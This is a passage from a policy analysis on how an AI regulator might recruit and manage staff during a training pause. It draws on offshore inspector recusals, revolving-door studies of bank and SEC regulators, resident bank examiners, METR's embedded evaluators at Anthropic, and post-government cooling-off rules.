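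By then about one in five of the 109 inspection staff had stepped aside from some duties because of a friend or relative. Among inspectors in the Lafayette office, the share was nearly 35%. In Lake Charles, nearly 30% of inspectors had come straight from an oil or gas company and could not inspect it. In a small office, recusals quickly reduce the number of available people. Suppose eight inspectors work in pairs, and three of them used to work for the same contractor. The manager can normally choose among 28 pairs, but only 10 of these can visit that contractor's platforms. If two of the other inspectors have relatives there, three pairs are left. The problem is worse in an office with only one petroleum engineer, which must borrow one from elsewhere whenever that engineer is recused.

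The rule drew criticism from opposite directions. POGO (2010), a watchdog group, was disappointed that it covered only offshore inspectors. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Much ado about nothing courtesy of the Associated Press* (2011) made light of the recusal figures and pointed out that proposed legislation would also require inspectors to have at least three years' experience. Industry is the obvious place to get that experience, so Congress would have been asking for the same industry ties it was complaining about. In defence, Bromwich argued that conflicts were unavoidable in such close-knit communities and "cannot be wished away", so the agency had to identify and manage them. The forms show that the agency did identify conflicts, but not whether inspectors with ties had been more lenient, a question that researchers have studied more closely in banking.

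Most recused offshore inspectors could still do useful work because about 130 companies held leases in the Gulf, and each recruit usually had to avoid only one. If an AI regulator oversaw five laboratories, a recruit from one of them would have to avoid a fifth of the industry. If the regulator hired most of its staff from one laboratory, as the Gulf offices did from Island, it might have almost nobody left to inspect that laboratory.

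### Where an AI halt would differ

Six months was too short to make drilling companies give up their crews, even though the government controlled the end date. The companies' warning about a longer stop suggests that the claim that a pause would move staff into regulators would become more plausible some time after that. Laboratories could probably keep their staff longer than drilling contractors could. The suspension left 591 deepwater wells producing oil, and a halt to training would likewise leave laboratories selling their existing models. But no customer on a long lease would have to pay for a laboratory's idle researchers, so the laboratory would have to cover the cost from sales or investors' money.

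Small suppliers suffered most in the Gulf because they had less money to keep people on and fewer other customers. Frontier laboratories also buy from smaller firms, such as those building training environments or preparing data. In a long halt, engineers at those firms might be the first to look for work and might be easier for a regulator to hire than laboratory staff. These engineers would also hold fewer laboratory shares, but most would never have run a frontier training effort.

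Idled workers would match the regulator's needs better in AI than they did in oil. Oil companies had very few of their own employees on each rig. Most of the idled people were drilling crews and well service staff, some of whom could have become inspectors after a training course. The petroleum engineers whom the regulator found hardest to hire mostly worked elsewhere, on projects that the suspension did not necessarily stop. A halt to AI training would idle the researchers a regulator wants most. A larger share of idled staff should therefore be worth recruiting, but laboratories would also have a stronger reason to keep them.

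Employers abroad would be a bigger obstacle to hiring for an AI regulator than they were for the oil regulator. Moving a drilling rig to another ocean is slow and costly, and the leases gave companies a reason to keep their rigs in the Gulf, but five of the 46 rigs had left by September 2010. Well service firms also redeployed some staff outside the Gulf. AI researchers could move more easily because they don't need a rig. If the halt applied only in the United States, a laboratory with a foreign office could move some of them there, and foreign competitors could offer jobs to the rest. Many are foreign citizens who could go home without a new visa.

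## Bank supervisors after 2008: who moved and what it did to enforcement

Whether officials go easier on an industry they have ties to is simpler to study in finance than in offshore drilling. Economists have tracked thousands of people moving between finance and government, and have compared some of their careers with enforcement records. American banks have supervisors working full-time in their offices, which Amodei cited as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories.

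### Thirty-four thousand careers

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied who moves between banking regulators and the private sector, and when. The main monthly household survey gave them only about 15 matches a year for government financial examiners, so they collected CVs from a professional networking site. Their sample was 34,064 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a regulator of savings banks that has since closed, or a state banking department. For each year from 1988 to 2013, they recorded whether each person was in regulation, in the private sector, studying or unemployed. They then compared moves by the same person in good and bad years.

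People moved between regulation and the private sector less often than the phrase "revolving door" suggests. In an average year, about 9% of the sample made such a move in either direction, while about 20% of a comparison group of private-sector workers changed jobs.

Net movement into regulation rose in all three recessions of the period. The table shows how much of the rise came from more people arriving and how much from fewer leaving. The figures are percentage points of the whole sample, averaged over a year entirely in recession and the year after it.

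| Years covered | Extra arrivals from the private sector | Fewer departures to it | Net gain for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2006 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 1988–2013 | 1.25 | 0.8 | about 2 |

Before the financial crisis, about 90% of the gain came from regulators staying in their jobs, because banks were hiring less. When the later years are included, arrivals account for about 60% of the gain. Lucca and his co-authors attribute this mainly to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave regulators more work and so more posts to fill. Bankers joined in larger numbers when the government had jobs for them, as oil workers did after the drilling ban.

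The sample is limited to people who post their CVs online, and about 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, where many employees never supervise a bank. The "private sector" category also includes employers other than banks.

The chain of factors at the start of this reference counts only arrivals, so it misses the largest effect before 2007, which was fewer departures. If laboratories stopped hiring, a CAISI researcher who would have left for OpenAI might stay. In ordinary years 3% to 3.5% of the sample left regulation for the private sector, so a fall of 1.35 points cuts departures by roughly 40%. Suppose UK AISI would otherwise lose 50 of its 100 technical staff in a year, as it would if all of them were on two-year terms. A 40% cut in departures would keep 20 of them, close to the 28 arrivals in the invented high case, but only if the pause lasted a year and the institute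 could extend their contracts. Over six weeks, the same rate would keep two or three people.

Even that may be an overestimate, because banks cut hiring of every kind in a recession, while a pause can increase a laboratory's need for some staff. During the 2026 pauses, Anthropic and OpenAI needed more people for security, monitoring and evaluation, which is the work government testers already do. A laboratory that stopped training models might still try to hire CAISI's staff.

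Regulators were also finding it harder to keep staff. About 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. People with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years.

### How industry ties could weaken or strengthen a regulator

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. The hypothetical laboratory engineer from earlier sections earns $400,000 in salary and $1.2 million in vesting shares a year, compared with $197,200 at the top of CAISI's range. If a lenient report raised an official's chance of getting such a job by five percentage points, it would add about $70,000 in expected pay for each year in that job, over a third of the government salary. But if laboratories preferred to hire the toughest and most capable testers, a tough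 report could bring the same gain. The pay gap strengthens either incentive but doesn't determine which one officials face.

Officials can also adopt the industry's outlook without wanting anything from it. An article in ProMarket argues that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission spend much of their time dealing with defence lawyers and hardly ever meet the lawyers who bring private suits for investors. They may therefore absorb the defence side's hostility to such suits. Someone who has spent five years at a laboratory may join a regulator already sharing the laboratory's outlook, and treat a risk as acceptable because every laboratory accepts it. Neither selling shares nor recusal from matters involving one company would change that outlook.

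Hiring from industry makes a regulator less dependent on what companies disclose. An engineer who has run training jobs knows which logs exist and which questions a company would rather not answer. The risk is that the regulator also takes on more of the companies' outlook.

Former officials may be worth hiring because they know the rules, and officials who expect this have a reason to show their skill by enforcing the rules hard. Zheng's review of the research, *The revolving door*, concluded that studies either find no clear sign of capture or find that officials who move to industry were more aggressive. He proposed that the incentive could still do harm, because officials may favour rules that increase demand for the expertise they will later sell. Lucca et al. call a similar idea "regulatory schooling". On this view, the public should worry more about needlessly complicated rules than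 about soft ones.

### Recruits from finance

Much less research exists on people who join a regulator from industry than on people who leave a regulator for industry. The best test is a small part of *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), a study of SEC trial lawyers. The study has career histories for 195 lawyer-case pairs. In 141 of these, the lawyer had come from a private law firm, and in 100 the firm had defended at least one client against the SEC in the study's data. These lawyers won about the same damages as their colleagues, and were about as likely to bring in criminal prosecutors or charge a chief executive.

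The result is reassuring, but a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. The lawyers had also worked for firms that represent many companies, while an engineer from Anthropic would have worked for one of the few companies an AI regulator oversees.

After 2008 the SEC also hired people who had worked in markets. Its inspector general had blamed its failure to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud partly on inexperienced staff. In 2009 the SEC set up a division for risk and financial innovation, whose recruits included Richard Bookstaber, a former hedge fund risk manager, and Gregg Berman, a physicist from RiskMetrics, which sold risk models to banks. Berman led the SEC's analysis of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Few lawyers could have done that work, which suggests that a single specialist can matter a good deal to a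 regulator.

Other appointments looked riskier. In 2009 the SEC enforcement division's first chief operating officer, Adam Storch, came from Goldman Sachs, and its director, Robert Khuzami, came from Deutsche Bank. Six months after Storch's appointment the SEC sued Goldman, which paid $550 million to settle. As an administrator, Storch would not have decided whether to sue, so the case shows only that his arrival didn't protect Goldman. Studies of the SEC mostly follow lawyers, because court records link them to particular cases. They provide little evidence on whether specialists such as Berman made enforcement stricter, or on how many of them had lost jobs in the crisis.

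The SEC could pay these recruits more than most agencies could. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress exempted it from the ordinary federal pay scale so that it could match the banking regulators' salaries. Its senior specialists can earn more than the $197,200 ceiling at CAISSI. Wall Street still paid far more, so recruits from there presumably had other motives too. CAISSI would find it harder to make the case for such an exemption, because fees on share trading offset the SEC's budget and CAISSI has no such income.

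### Officials who leave for industry

In the main part of the SEC study, deHaan and his colleagues traced the later careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The SEC settles 93% of such cases, so winning or losing is a poor measure of effort. The researchers instead measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal prosecutors joined the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

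Lawyers who later joined law firms were about as tough overall as those who stayed, though they won larger damages in the cases that had any. The clearest difference was among lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely when the future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work rather than at the median. The result held when the researchers allowed for each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, a check on whether better lawyers simply attract better offers.

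Some of their findings point the other way. Among lawyers who went to these specialist firms, those based in Washington, who had the easiest access to senior officials, were less likely to have criminal proceedings attached to their cases. Damages were lower when the defending law firm employed more former SEC lawyers, which suggests alumni may use their influence after they leave. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged chief executives less often, although a comparison of 15 lawyers' final-year cases with their own earlier ones showed no difference.

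The study can't detect cases that the SEC never brought. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before any litigation. To test for this indirectly, the researchers looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore. They reasoned that a lawyer eager to please industry would have to show leniency in the charges instead, but they found no sign of such leniency. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes activity that court records miss, with former employees helping companies to influence new rules, answer investigations and win exemptions. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

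In banking, Lucca and his co-authors counted the harshest public orders, such as those that suspend a bank's deposit insurance or force it to stop a practice. If officials traded leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for industry when their agency is strict. But ten more such orders by an agency in one state and year were associated with a rise in departures of about 0.4 percentage points and a rise in arrivals of about 2.5 points. They rightly called this test naïve, because a wave of failing banks leads an agency both to issue orders and to hire, regardless of its staff's career motives. However, their related work also linked strictness to departures, finding that state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector.

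Companies seem to value what former regulators know. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms pay former regulators a salary premium, and that measures of a firm's risk fall in the quarter after it hires one. The fall is largest for recruits from the agencies that check whether banks are financially sound. The paper also found that a firm's share price rises by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announces the hire. The drop in risk suggests that the new hires do real work, although investors may also be paying for influence. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites the same research to report that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had a former regulator on the board or in senior management.

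Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 largest diversified American banks and found that the five biggest were more likely to hire the regulators who had gained the most knowledge and contacts in office. If AI followed the same pattern, the best government testers would go to the richest laboratories, which already have the most influence.

These findings apply only partly to AI. deHaan and his colleagues found no lawyer who joined a law firm they had litigated against, and suggested that lawyers avoid such an obvious conflict because it would attract public scrutiny. A government tester would find that conflict harder to avoid, because there are so few frontier laboratories that the tester would probably have tested the models of any they joined. Law firms that defend clients against the SEC also want people who know how it works, so a record of tough cases helps a lawyer get hired. A laboratory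 that rehires an engineer mainly wants someone who can train models, and having been strict in government would not demonstrate that skill. A record of strictness might matter more to a laboratory's evaluation team, especially once regulators could impose penalties.

A laboratory employee recruited temporarily during a pause would return to the same laboratory within a year or two. None of these studies isolates people who moved in both directions, so the results on arrivals and departures can't simply be added together. The SEC lawyers were also uncertain of getting the better jobs they hoped for, whereas an engineer returning to a former team may already know who will read their application.

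### Supervisors inside the bank

A regulator can also learn about an industry by placing its staff inside companies. At the largest American banks, resident examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve work on site full-time. They read internal reports, meet risk managers, examine particular business lines in depth and tell the bank what to fix. If it doesn't comply, their agency can lower the bank's confidential rating or issue a binding order.

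Bank supervisors had a poor record before the financial crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors had missed. Staff told him that colleagues were too deferential to banks and waited too long for consensus, and some thought that examiners stationed in a bank soon adopted its point of view. Senate investigators found that Washington Mutual's supervisors had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008 without forcing the bank, the largest ever to fail in the United States, to correct them.

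Agencies enlarged their teams after the crisis, with mixed results. About 110 examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when one of its trading units lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left the unit's results out of some of its regular reports to the OCC. Also in 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

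Examiners do make a difference, though. In 1983 a regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff did not move with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that savings banks in the region took more risks while examinations lapsed, and that their failures cost more. The office lost its examiners for reasons unrelated to the banks' health, so this is unusually good evidence that supervision reduces risk. However, it concerns examiners in general, not those who work inside a bank all year.

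One way to keep examiners from growing too close to a bank is to rotate them regularly. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reported in June that the Government Accountability Office had again criticised the FDIC for not requiring rotation of the case managers on its supervisory teams. However, each new examiner must learn the bank from scratch, and a small AI regulator might have nobody to rotate.

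Political choices affect examiners too. In October 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight banks need as AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous.

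### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would check a laboratory's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. In November he made them one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic had started in October with a team from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools much like that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say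 publicly that it finds the deletions excessive, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR also keeps the team's work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic compared this with bank examination, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The table sets out where the two differ.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
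| Employer | Government agency | Non-profit |
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's consent |
| Power to compel changes | Yes, through the agency | None |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with limited redactions |
| Size of team | About 110 at JPMorgan in 2012 | 6 |

The right to publish is an advantage over bank examination, where outsiders may learn of a warning only after a bank has failed. Otherwise, bank examiners are in a stronger position. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. He also quoted METR's own statement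 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some laboratory staff.

Legislation could make access compulsory, but it would not weaken those social ties. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, such as holding no shares in the company, address financial interests but not shared outlook. Beim's interviews suggest that shared outlook is the harder problem, and someone who works in the same office as a laboratory's staff every day is more exposed to it than a tester in Washington.

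Embedding is still a strong way for governments to gain expertise. A regulator could send its own employees into laboratories, where they would see current training methods without having worked for a laboratory. They would draw a government salary and have no unvested shares to give up. Placing six people in each of five laboratories would cost about $7.7 million a year at the earlier estimate of $256,000 each, which is most of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. The staff would need enough skill to follow what they saw, though, and Anthropic lists expertise in frontier models as the first requirement for evaluators. METR meets it partly through people such as its founder, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI. With embedding, a regulator would need fewer former laboratory researchers, but it would still need a few.

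A pause would be a better time to start such a scheme than to recruit. Laboratory staff would have more time to explain their systems, and the evaluators could watch them rebuild monitoring and repair training environments. Government employees who had already passed background checks could start within days. They could also check whether a company had stopped training. A recruit would arrive too late to do this, and an engineer on loan from a laboratory could not do it fairly.

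### Waiting periods after leaving government

A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do for some time after they leave government. These rules vary in what they forbid, which matters a great deal to an engineer who plans to return to a laboratory.

Some rules ban former regulators from taking certain jobs, while others ban only contact with their old agency. Under federal law, senior examiners may not take pay from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. At the SEC, a former senior official may not appear before the agency for a client for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that Khuzami could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes when he joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

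A contact ban would barely affect a returning engineer, since people who train models rarely represent their company before a regulator. It would also do little to reduce the incentive to please a future employer while in office. An employment ban addresses that incentive, but it could be very expensive for the recruit. If the hypothetical engineer resigned, served nine months and then waited a year before going back, they would give up about $1 million during the service and up to $1.6 million during the wait, less whatever they earned elsewhere. Few people would accept that to help during a pause.

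People respond to these restrictions. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied federal salaries around the level that triggers a one-year restriction and found an unusual number of employees just below it, which suggests that some gave up a raise to avoid the restriction. Those employees already worked for the government, so the study can't show how many outsiders decline to apply. Lucca and his co-authors warned that tighter rules could make it harder for regulators to attract and keep talent unless other incentives also changed, and deHaan and his colleagues expected that an agency that closed the revolving door would have to pay more or accept weaker lawyers.

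If the one-year ban covered only companies the official had tested, it would deter fewer temporary recruits. An engineer from Anthropic would normally stay out of Anthropic's affairs for the first year, as the oil inspectors had to avoid their old employers for two. After nine months of testing OpenAI's and Google's models, the engineer could return to Anthropic at once and would have to wait only to join OpenAI or Google. But they would bring back what they had learned about two competitors, which is also a problem with staff on loan. An engineer who stayed two years could have tested every American laboratory, including Anthropic, and would then have to wait a year before working for any of them.
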